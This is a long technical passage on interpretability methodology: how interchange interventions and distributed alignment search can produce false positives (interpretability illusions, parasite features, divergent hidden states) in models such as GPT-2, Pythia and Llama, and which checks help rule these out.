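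It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, although several of their examples are circles and helices. They also cite a 2021 study in which non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones, but a probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information it recovers. The case against linear maps has been proven for small recurrent networks but is still open for large language models.

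*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't hesitate to try more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that they design demanding tasks and check rigorously whether the causal pathway they find is genuine. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think that a variable is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

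### The same dispute about probes

Researchers who use probes had this argument first. A simple probe may miss information that is present in the hidden state. A powerful probe may do the work itself, for example by reading x and y separately and adding them. Several proposals followed:

- In 2019, Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy with how well the same probe learns random labels.
- In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting the accuracy that a probe can reach at each level of complexity.
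- In the same year, Voita and Titov scored probes by description length, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to extract the labels.

None of these settled the question, and the theorem shows that interchange interventions don't avoid it, even though a swap has to work through the network's own later layers. The first half of the proof is an argument about probes, since a sufficiently powerful probe can read any variable from a hidden state that identifies the input. The second half uses the alignment map to choose the hidden state that the later layers receive, which a probe can't do. At worst, a powerful probe detects information that the network doesn't use, but a powerful alignment map can also make the network appear to use it.

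The second of the three proposals carries over well. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues compared maps of different complexity throughout training. The model began to master the task at about step 3,000. The eight-layer RevNet scored close to perfect throughout, even before the model was trained, so its score doesn't show what the model had learned. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. The orthogonal map came close to a perfect score only at the end, and its score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

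Knowing that some map reaches an IIA of 100 percent is therefore much less informative than knowing the simplest map that does. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, which suggests that the model was reorganising its hidden states in a way that suits the algorithm. The researchers say this inclines them to believe that storage is linear here, but they can't justify the inference formally. They also found that the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even this map may have learned part of the task.

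Nobody has a principled way to decide when a map is too complex. A two-layer RevNet might fairly describe how one model stores a variable, but with another model, the RevNet might itself do the computation that we attribute to the model.

### Fixing the map in advance

We can also avoid the problem by not training a map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) starts with a trained network and replaces some of its hidden neurons with constants or with simple functions of the remaining neurons. The resulting smaller network takes the place of the algorithm. The map only reads off the activations of the remaining neurons, so it can't compute anything itself.

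This also makes it possible to guarantee a minimum IIA. Suppose that, after a swap, the original network's top answer leads the runner-up by a comfortable margin. The smaller network can then give a different answer only if its output scores differ substantially from the original's. For any tolerance ε,

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε²

Here M(2ε) is the share of swaps in which the lead is at most 2ε, and D is the average squared difference between the two networks' output scores. If the lead is always at least 10 and D is 1, we can set ε just below 5, so the IIA must be at least about 96 percent.

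Asiaee can show that the smaller network responds to swaps as the original does, but someone still has to work out what the smaller network is doing. To find out whether a model adds x and y, a researcher first needs a map from activations to sums, and so must again decide which maps to allow.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards against maps complex enough to make any algorithm fit. Each variable of the algorithm should correspond to a separate group of low-level variables. The score should penalise maps that implicitly assume a causal influence doesn't exist. Researchers should also intervene on several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but don't remove it.

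The first safeguard provides most of the protection against the theorem, but only if the groups consist of the system's original variables. Because the map in the proof can redefine the coordinates first, it also gives each variable separate coordinates and gets every joint swap right.

### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers have met this problem before. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that under a loose definition of implementation, practically any physical system implements any computation. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose a computation alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has carried out the computation under the loose definition.

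The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the system must have the right counterfactuals, as well as matching what actually happened. If it had been in a different state, it would still have done what the computation requires. Our labels don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started in B. Chalmers also broke the state of a computation into components, and called the result a combinatorial-state automaton. The physical system must have a part for each component, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror those between the components.

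Requiring counterfactuals is a good answer to the argument about the rock, but it doesn't answer the theorem. An interchange intervention is already a counterfactual test, since it checks what the network would output if P had a different value. With the map in the two-bit example, every such test gives the correct output. Requiring more tests of this kind would not help, because the proof guarantees the correct output for every swap.

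The requirement that the parts be separate is more promising. If a part has to be a group of neurons, the requirement correctly excludes the two-bit network, but it also wrongly excludes the trained hierarchical equality network, which encodes the results of its equality comparisons along directions that mix many neurons. If a part can be any coordinate of any invertible map, the requirement excludes nothing. In the proof, both coordinates contain the code for the entire hidden state, so they are not separate. Chalmers's answer therefore helps only after we have decided which ways of dividing up a network are legitimate.

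The theorem is also weaker than Putnam's claim in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, whereas a rock doesn't perform any task. It implies that all the ways of computing the same answers become indistinguishable, not that every network computes everything.

### Which maps count as evidence

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows how hard it is to decide when a map is too flexible. The circuit solves the shape-matching task with two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but no variable does the same for the second pair. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four shapes and then copies to the output.

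However, the second pair matches if and only if D₁ and D₂ are equal. A simple invertible map can therefore turn D₁ and D₂ into two values that indicate whether each pair matches. Under this map, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares those two values.

On BBCD, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so D₁ is "true" and D₂ is "false". If we set D₁ to "false" directly, the output stays "false", because nothing downstream depends on D₁. If we instead use the map to change the first verdict and keep the second, both verdicts will be "no match". The map then also has to change D₂, which holds the final answer, to "true", and this makes the output "true", as the algorithm predicts.

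Many people would say that this circuit doesn't compare two verdicts. Geiger and colleagues consider several ways to justify this intuition. We could allow only a narrow class of maps, such as linear ones, require the parts to be natural in some deeper sense, or add a separate theory of what it takes for a state to represent something. They object that the usual causal account of explanation doesn't give enough support for such restrictions. On that account, a good explanation lets us predict what would happen if things were different and control the system, and the map does both. We can even use it to change one verdict without changing the other.

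They therefore accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, and in principle they accept the same for the maps in the theorem. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. This is consistent, but it makes "implements" a weak claim. Researchers who ask which algorithm a network uses normally want an explanation, so they still have to decide which maps provide one.

### Predicting inputs that the map has never seen

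Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict behaviour in new circumstances. If a child solves the shape-matching task by comparing two verdicts, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to solve the task with arrows. A map that works only because someone chose a hidden state for each combination of familiar inputs gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold on new inputs. They suggest this may be part of the appeal of linear maps, since a variable in a form the network can easily use is more likely to take the right value on an unfamiliar input.

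The theorem shows that a perfect map exists when all the inputs are known in advance, which Sutter and colleagues call an extreme form of overfitting. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

Reversible networks (RevNets) with many layers learned maps that were nearly perfect on new swaps for the algorithms that store verdicts. They failed only for the algorithm that stores the first object, although Geiger and colleagues write that even these networks couldn't learn the required maps. An ordinary split between training and test data is therefore too weak a check, because a flexible map can pass it even on an untrained language model.

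A harder train-test split did reveal the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA was low. The proposed algorithm depends only on the order in which the sentence names people, so a map that had found this variable should have worked on the new names too.

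## False positives with linear maps

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, but a linear swap can still give a false positive. It can pick up a difference that the network doesn't use and, based on that difference, push the hidden state in a direction that changes the output. Testing on new inputs may not expose this, because they usually contain the same difference.

### How a swap connects two unrelated directions

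In "The woman next to the counter is", the verb is singular because there is one woman, and the subject's gender doesn't affect it. Suppose a network's hidden state consists of two numbers, d and s. The first is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones. The later layers use only s, and choose a plural verb if it is above 0. Every test sentence has a singular subject, so s is always −1.

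A researcher proposes the false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Swapping d alone doesn't change the verb because the later layers ignore d, and swapping s alone doesn't change it because s is −1 on both inputs. But a DAS swap along the direction (1, 1) changes the verb. With the masculine base (−2, −1) and the feminine source (2, −1), the source minus the base is (4, 0). The part of this difference along (1, 1) is (2, 2), and adding it to the base gives (0, 1). Now s is above 0, so the verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts.

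| Base | Source | Hidden state after the swap | Network's verb | False rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Feminine | (0, 1) | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (0, −3) | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine | Masculine | (−2, −1) | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | (2, −1) | Singular | Plural |

A researcher who tests only pairs that differ in gender will report an IIA of 100 percent. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the score is 75 percent. The last row shows that the rule is false. A run without a swap would show this too, because the network writes "The woman is". The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, since the verb was already singular before the swap.

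This rule is easy to reject because it gets ordinary sentences wrong, but the same kind of false positive is much harder to notice when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In their account, the swap combines two directions. The disconnected direction differs between the base and the source but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

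Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) on the base input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the source input 5. Copying the third neuron's value from the source run into the base run makes the output 5, as it should. But swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) also makes the output 5. This swap leaves the third neuron unchanged and produces the state (3, 2, 1), which gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first neuron never affects the output and the second is 0 on every input, so neither carries x to the output when the network runs normally.

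Makelov and colleagues expected to find such directions in the MLPs of language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In GPT-2 small, the MLP turns the residual stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 activations, then uses a matrix to turn these back into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions in the activations therefore have no effect on what the MLP adds. If one attention head passes information to another through the residual stream, an MLP between them also receives that information, so its activations will reflect it even if the MLP contributes nothing.

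They tested this on sentences such as one where John gives something to Mary. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name comes first, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the recipient. The MLP in layer 8 did not seem to play a significant part.

The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. A successful swap makes GPT-2 answer with the giver's name, which is wrong for the base sentence. They measured how much the swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A 100 percent reduction means the preference disappeared on average, and a larger one means it reversed.

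To check for an illusion, the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction and swapped activations along the rest. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so for directions in that stream they kept only the part that three of the name-copying heads read.

| What was swapped | MLP: preference reduced by | MLP: wrong name given | Residual stream: preference reduced by | Residual stream: wrong name given |
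|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole state at that site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, while the one in the MLP lost most of it. Copying all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened GPT-2's preference for the right name. If the MLP were passing on the order of the names, this should have had at least roughly the same effect as copying one direction. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

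The training and test sentences had different names, objects and wording. In the previous section, testing on new names revealed that a flexible map had failed to find the variable. Testing on new names doesn't reveal this kind of false positive, because the order of the names affects the MLP's activations in the same way whatever the names are.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Intervening on a single direction in an MLP could change the fact, but the effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits facts by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix, succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The researchers showed that intervening on one direction can often approximate such an edit, and that this intervention also stopped working when they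 removed the disconnected part.

### Does a disconnected part make a direction false?

Geiger and other researchers behind DAS replied within a few months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024). They argue that these are discoveries about how networks represent information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. A layer's activations vary with the input in whatever directions the earlier weights produce. Those directions need not avoid the ones the next layer ignores, so even a genuine variable will often have a disconnected part.

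They apply the test to the copying network's third neuron, with direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8, while a swap along the full direction changes it to 5. The remainder keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so the test rejects a genuine direction.

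This number depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder has a length of about 0.45, but the DAS formula needs a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the swap gives 5 and the third neuron passes, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger. The false direction also passes, because its remainder lies on the same line. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. So the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Only one direction in the hidden layer affects the network's single output, so every remainder lies along it. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the problem doesn't directly apply to the results in the table.

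Wu and colleagues also point out that the copying network can be described in another way. If we rotate its first two neurons by 45 degrees, each of the new coordinates holds a copy of x, apart from a constant factor. One copy adds x to the output and the other subtracts it, while the third neuron adds x as before:

output = x − x + x

A swap along (1, 1, 0) replaces only the first copy, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Described this way, the swap changes a real copy of x whose effect another copy normally cancels.

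Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between genuine and false directions is artificial in the copying network, but not in GPT-2. There, a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. It would also mean that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains copies that cancel each other, which they find implausible. Their argument is convincing for the MLP in layer 8, given that random weights worked as well, but making it requires knowing the rest of the circuit, not just the learned direction and its score.

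The two groups also disagree about how strong the evidence from GPT-2 is. The model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right, but swaps along the MLP direction produced the intended name only 4.2 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues would report that as a failure to find the variable. When they repeated the experiment, DAS scored about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, so IIA led to the right conclusion at both sites.

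They also object to measuring the preference, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent halves the preference but changes practically nothing. But GPT-2 started from a much stronger preference, favouring the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A reduction of 46.7 percent on the researchers' logarithmic scale would leave about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task like this, and that three with the same effect would together reverse the answer.

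The objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The algorithm behind the swap was the trivial model, which just returns the source's answer. The result shows that such directions exist, but not that DAS would find them when trained and tested on different facts. The two sides later worked together to some extent, as Geiger also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

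### Hidden states that no input produces

The swap in the gender example set s to 1, although s was −1 on every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines how often interventions create states outside the network's natural range, and when this matters.

When researchers swap single coordinates between hidden states, it is hard to avoid producing states outside the natural range. Suppose all the natural hidden states for some class lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some combination will fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with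 the coordinate axes. They also measured the hidden states that three common methods produce, including Boundless DAS. In each case, these states differed from natural states by more than natural states differ from each other.

Many of these differences are harmless. A change in a direction that the next layer ignores can't affect what that layer computes. If later layers use only the sign of a number, a swap that changes it from 2 to 7 doesn't affect them either. Even if the new combination of values never occurs naturally, the later layers compute the same output as they would for one that does.

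A difference can also be harmless for one claim but not for another. For example, if two neurons' changes cancel when the next layer adds them, the changes don't affect a claim about the sum, but they may make a claim about either neuron's contribution wrong.

In the harmful cases, the swap produces the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that chooses class A if any of three hidden units is active. Inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, never the third, and inputs from class B activate none. An intervention then adds the average difference between the two classes to a state from class B:

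(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

The network now outputs A, as a researcher would predict. But the first two units stay inactive, and the third unit alone produces this output. A researcher who saw only the output would think the intervention had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising class A.

The side effects of such a state may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the later layers also receive a context value, and a high enough value makes the network output a third class, C. After the same intervention, the network outputs the expected class, A, when this value is below 0.75, and C when it is higher. With natural states, it switches to C only above 1.25. A test that always sets the context value to 0.5 would miss the problem.

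### Keeping swaps close to natural states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose adds a second goal to the training of DAS. For each swap, they collect natural hidden states from inputs that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce. The average of these states, h_CL, serves as a target, and training penalises the swapped state ĥ for being far from it:

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

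total loss = ε × L_CL + L_DAS

The first term of L_CL measures the distance between the two vectors, and the second measures whether they point the same way. L_DAS is the usual loss on the network's output, and ε sets the weight of L_CL.

The researchers first added this to the price-tagging experiment from the Alpaca study. For small ε, the swapped states moved closer to the natural ones and IIA did not fall.

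They then changed the loss to cover only the subspaces that hold the algorithm's variables and trained without L_DAS. This experiment used artificial hidden states for ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise. They compared the swapped states with the natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. This distance was 0.032 with the ordinary DAS loss and 0.007 with the new one. IIA was almost the same, at 99.7 and 99.88 percent respectively.

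The new loss did help when the researchers learned an alignment on some of the classes and tested it on the others. The alignment transferred better than one learned with ordinary DAS, and alignments that produced less natural states tended to transfer worse. This is encouraging, but the task was simple and artificial, and the researchers stress that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of a hidden route.

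An average of natural states isn't always natural either. In the network with classes A and B, the average of the two class A states activates no hidden unit, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

The new loss should help with the gender example, though. Under the false rule, the target for a swap that brings in a feminine subject is the average feminine state, (2, −1). In that state, s is −1 and the verb is singular, so a swap that reaches the target can't produce the plural verb that the rule predicts.

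### Parasite features

The disconnected direction in Makelov and colleagues' account has no effect on anything downstream. *Parasite Features* drops this requirement. A language model uses the subject's gender, for example to choose between "he" and "she", but not to choose between "is" and "are". A swap can still connect gender to the choice between "is" and "are".

The paper defines a discriminative direction as one that separates the inputs into two groups, such as masculine and feminine subjects. A steering direction is one that predictably changes the output when an intervention moves the hidden state along it. If an alignment map combines one direction of each kind, and the network uses the two independently, the map creates a parasite feature. The steering direction may be active in normal use, so the swapped state can be one that the network often reaches, but only on other inputs.

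The main theorem states when an invertible linear map can make this connection. The two directions must not be parallel, and five quantities have to satisfy an inequality:

gap / spread > (max + t) / (2c)

- The discriminative values are above c for one group and below −c for the other, and spread is the largest difference within a group.
- The output is of one kind when the steering value is above t and of the other kind when it is below −t. The largest natural steering value, ignoring its sign, is max, and gap is the smallest distance between a natural value and a threshold.

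Roughly, the two groups must be far enough apart that swapping inputs between them moves the output across the boundary, and inputs in the same group must be close enough together that swapping them doesn't.

Suppose the gender signal in the first example is weaker, with d between 0.35 and 0.45 for feminine subjects and between −0.45 and −0.35 for masculine ones, and s still at −1. If c is 0.3 and t is 0.1, the left side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the right side is 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.8, so the condition holds. One map that works rewrites the hidden state as two coordinates, d and s − 3d. On a masculine base with d = −0.4, the second coordinate is 0.2. If we replace d with 0.4 from a feminine source and keep the second coordinate at 0.2, s becomes 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.4, and the verb becomes plural.

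A DAS rotation can't do this because, unlike a general linear map, it can't amplify a weak signal. The most it can add to s is half the difference in d, which is 0.4 here, so s only rises to −0.6. The paper's second theorem, which covers rotations, therefore has stricter conditions. It requires c to be larger than max + t and limits how much inputs in the same group may differ along both directions. The original example, with d at −2 and +2, meets these conditions, but the weaker version doesn't.

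Both theorems also need the network to give the algorithm's answer when nothing is swapped, a condition the paper doesn't list. The proofs show that a swap between two inputs from the same group leaves the output unchanged, so the result matches the algorithm only if the original output did. The network in the gender example doesn't meet this condition. When the base and the source are the same feminine sentence, the swap leaves the hidden state unchanged under every invertible map, so the verb stays singular, while the false rule predicts a plural.

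### Making gender control the verb

The researchers tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number well. They used sentences like "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained the map on the hidden state at the subject's last token.

Standard DAS rotations had some effect but were unreliable. The researchers then allowed slightly more flexible maps, which rotate the whole hidden state and apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In their experiments, the linear map only stretched or shrank the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular directions. The swap still replaced a single coordinate. With these maps, changing the subject's gender strongly affected the verb in many layers, including on sentences held out of training.

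Training included same-gender pairs, but the intended result for them was no change. The experiment therefore shows that swapping one gender for the other can control the verb. It doesn't show that the full rule passes, because the rule predicts a plural verb for every feminine source, even when both subjects are feminine.

The score for this task measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the swap raises the odds of the intended verb form. Like Makelov and colleagues' measure, it can rise without changing which verb form is more likely. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.83 with the more flexible maps (about a 17-fold rise in the odds) and 2.03 with rotations (about 8-fold). In GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as the flexible maps, with best scores of 2.53 for rotations and 2.46 for the flexible maps. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but they raise the possibility that ordinary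 DAS was finding parasite features in that model.

They also made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B classified sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The map had to connect entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic raised the odds of the intended answer over the other about 37-fold. As with the names in GPT-2, unfamiliar words didn't expose the false feature, because Llama distinguishes a concert from a breakfast even if neither word was in the training pairs.

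### The carry in Llama's addition

The paper's second main case involves a variable that researchers had good reason to look for, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender determines the form of the verb. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so a person writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes an algorithm with a variable for this carry. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 percent of such sums right, but DAS rotations had failed to find the variable.

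With 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, the swap should remove the carry and change the answer to 81. The more flexible maps could produce this change, and worked best in layer 20. Unlike the gender rule, this algorithm also gives the right answer without a swap, so ordinary inputs don't reveal a problem.

The map may have succeeded because Llama stores the carry in a form that rotations can't isolate, or because the map connected the information about the ones digits to some other direction that changes the answer by 10. To decide between these explanations, the researchers plotted the two coordinates that the map had adjusted. They moved the hidden state of a randomly chosen sum to each point in this plane and recorded how the answer changed.

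To see what a genuine variable looks like on such a plot, they first trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region where the model chooses singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. The same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

In the plot for the carry, by contrast, sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where moving a sum's state did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the state moved away from both groups, at right angles to the line between them. The plot for the gender rule had the same pattern.

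The swap works because replacing one coordinate moves a sum off to the side, into a region where the answer changes. Replacing both would move it to where the other group lies, and according to the plot, the answer would stay the same. If the plane held the carry, replacing both coordinates should have removed the carry from 27 + 64. Copying GPT-2's whole MLP was informative for the same reason.

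The researchers then trained new maps so that the same difference between the sums would change the answer by another amount, from 1 to 9. If the amount is 3, for instance, the swap should turn 91 into 88. No sensible algorithm for addition has such a variable, but every one of these maps succeeded in at least 96.6 percent of cases. The paper's most persuasive evidence is that the method succeeds just as easily with these amounts as with 10. A high score for 10 is therefore no reason to believe in that feature, though this doesn't prove the feature is false.

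Finally, the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama's hidden state and let it add normally:

| What was removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The subspace found for the carry | 98.8% |
| A random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If Llama depended on this subspace for the carry, removing it should lower accuracy far more. About 45 percent of sums with random digits need a carry. A model that never carried would get all of those wrong, and one that always carried would get even more wrong, so accuracy would fall to about 55 percent at best. Removing the subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, or three extra mistakes per thousand sums.

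The small drop may still mean that the subspace contributes a little to addition. If the ± 0.13 is a standard deviation, 98.8 percent is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average for random subspaces. But with only ten random trials and so few mistakes, it is hard to tell.

The researchers caution that other parts of a network can compensate when one part is missing, so a network may keep working without something it normally uses. The removal test therefore shows that Llama can add without this subspace, but not that Llama never uses it. Together with the plot and the maps for other amounts, the test is good evidence that this particular feature is false. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else, or in a non-linear form that none of these maps could find.

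## Checks that a positive result should survive

Suppose DAS finds a subspace with an IIA of 90 percent on new pairs of inputs, at a site where a swap with no effect would give 50 percent. Further checks can still overturn this result. It makes sense to start with the two that test whether the search would have succeeded regardless of what the network had learned. If it would have, the other checks hardly matter.

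### An untrained network

The first check repeats the whole search on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same site, subspace size and training pairs. This network hasn't learned any algorithm, so if it scores nearly as high as the trained one, the search itself produced the effect. This happened when reversible networks fitted untrained Pythia models.

A low score on the untrained network is less informative. Training creates many directions that DAS can combine into a false feature, so it may find one in the trained network even if it finds none in the untrained one.

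Researchers can learn more by repeating the search at several points during training. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, did this with Pythia-1B, which has to learn that "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not the same words beginning with "The athlete". DAS found some effect even before training began, so the existence of an effect meant little. The places where it found the effect were more informative:

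- By step 1,000, swaps worked at the first word and the main verb.
- By step 2,000, they also worked at "has" in the middle layers.
- By step 3,000, they worked at "that" too.

Swaps along directions found by probes had effects at mostly the same positions. If an effect moves as the network learns, and a second method finds it in the same places, it is hard to explain as a product of the search alone.

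### A control task with arbitrary labels

The second check keeps the trained network but trains DAS on an arbitrary goal. Hewitt and Liang compared a probe with one trained on random labels, and CausalGym adapts this comparison to swaps.

The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks. In one of them, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". A swap along a single direction should make the model prefer "are". Arora and colleagues trained each direction on 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others. They measured the effect as

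effect = log( [p(is) / p(are)] before the swap × [p(are) / p(is)] after the swap )

If the model favours "is" by 20 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 5 to 1 after it, the effect is log(100), or about 4.6. An effect of 0 means the swap didn't change the odds. For each layer, the researchers took the token position with the largest average effect, then averaged these effects over the layers.

In the control task, DAS has to make the model choose between "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are", with one word assigned to singular subjects and the other to plural subjects. English has no such rule, so the model shouldn't have one either. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table compares DAS with swaps along the direction that a linear probe uses.

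| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had about three times the effect of the probe, but it was less selective in every model with 160 million parameters or more. DAS trains on the model's outputs, so it can adapt its direction to "dog" and "give", unlike the probe, which learns only to tell singular subjects from plural ones. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to this flexibility.

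The control task amounts to deliberately building a parasite feature that connects the subject's number to the choice between "dog" and "give". If the search scores nearly as well on this task as on the real one, the real score is not evidence for or against the variable, because a powerful search would have "found" the variable whether or not the network stores it.

A control is stricter if its labels are outputs that the network often produces. "Dog" is a very unlikely word after "The author near the senators", so a search might fail on it only because the output is hard to reach. *Parasite Features* used such labels to test Llama's addition, and found maps that could change the answer by 3 or 7 as easily as by the 10 that a carry would add.

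### New words, templates and ranges

The next check is to freeze the subspace and test it on inputs unlike those in training. A random split of similar sentences is not enough, because the same words and templates can appear in both the training and test sets.

The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a result generalizes to new entities and to new templates. It contains facts about five types of entity, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates. One version of the test holds back a quarter of the entities and uses familiar templates, while the other holds back a quarter of the templates and uses familiar entities.

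In the early layers of Llama 2 7B, the first version exposed a problem: the subspaces failed to change the attributes of unseen entities. This is probably because an early hidden state holds little more than the entity's name. If the model has not yet retrieved a city's country, DAS can only learn the answer separately for each city.

For numerical inputs, researchers can train the subspace on small sums and test it on larger ones. A failure is hard to interpret because the network might switch to another method for large sums. Researchers should check that the network still gets the larger sums right, then train a new subspace on them. If the new subspace works, the network may store the variable differently in the two ranges. If it also fails, the algorithm may apply only to small sums.

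A subspace that passes this check has not memorised particular words, but it could still be a false feature based on a general difference between inputs, such as the order of names for GPT-2 or the topic of a sentence for Llama.

### Several seeds

Researchers should report the median and range over several seeds, not only the best score. If one run succeeds but most fail, a low score for a rival algorithm is weak evidence against it.

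Seeds that agree on the score may still disagree on the subspace. For two subspaces with k directions each, described by the matrices R₁ and R₂, a simple measure is

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of R₁ᵀR₂) / k

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical. For two random subspaces, it averages k/d, where k is the number of directions in each subspace and d is the size of the hidden state, so with 4 directions out of 4,096 it would be about 0.001. High scores with low overlap could mean that the network stores several copies of the variable, or that there are many ways to force the output. Either possibility calls for more tests.

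Agreement between search seeds can't rule out a false connection that every run finds. To support a claim about how a type of network usually solves a task, researchers also need to test networks trained from different seeds, since these may use different algorithms.

### Removing the subspace

Removing a subspace tests whether the network depends on it, whereas a swap shows only that the subspace can control the output. When the supposed carry subspace in Llama's addition was removed, almost nothing changed. That was a strong reason for doubt but not proof, because other parts of a network can compensate for the removal.

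Damage from removing a feature doesn't prove that the feature is genuine, either. In the example of the false gender rule, the hidden state was (d, s), where d held the subject's gender and the network chose a plural verb if s was above 0. The false feature lay along (1, 1). Removing this direction from the state for a man changes (−2, −1) to (−0.5, 0.5), so the network writes "The man are". The removal does damage because the false direction overlaps with s, which the network uses.

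Replacing the component along the direction with its average over the inputs is safer. In this example, the state for a man becomes (−1, 0) and the state for a woman becomes (1, −2). Neither has s above 0, so both verbs stay singular, though the first only narrowly does.

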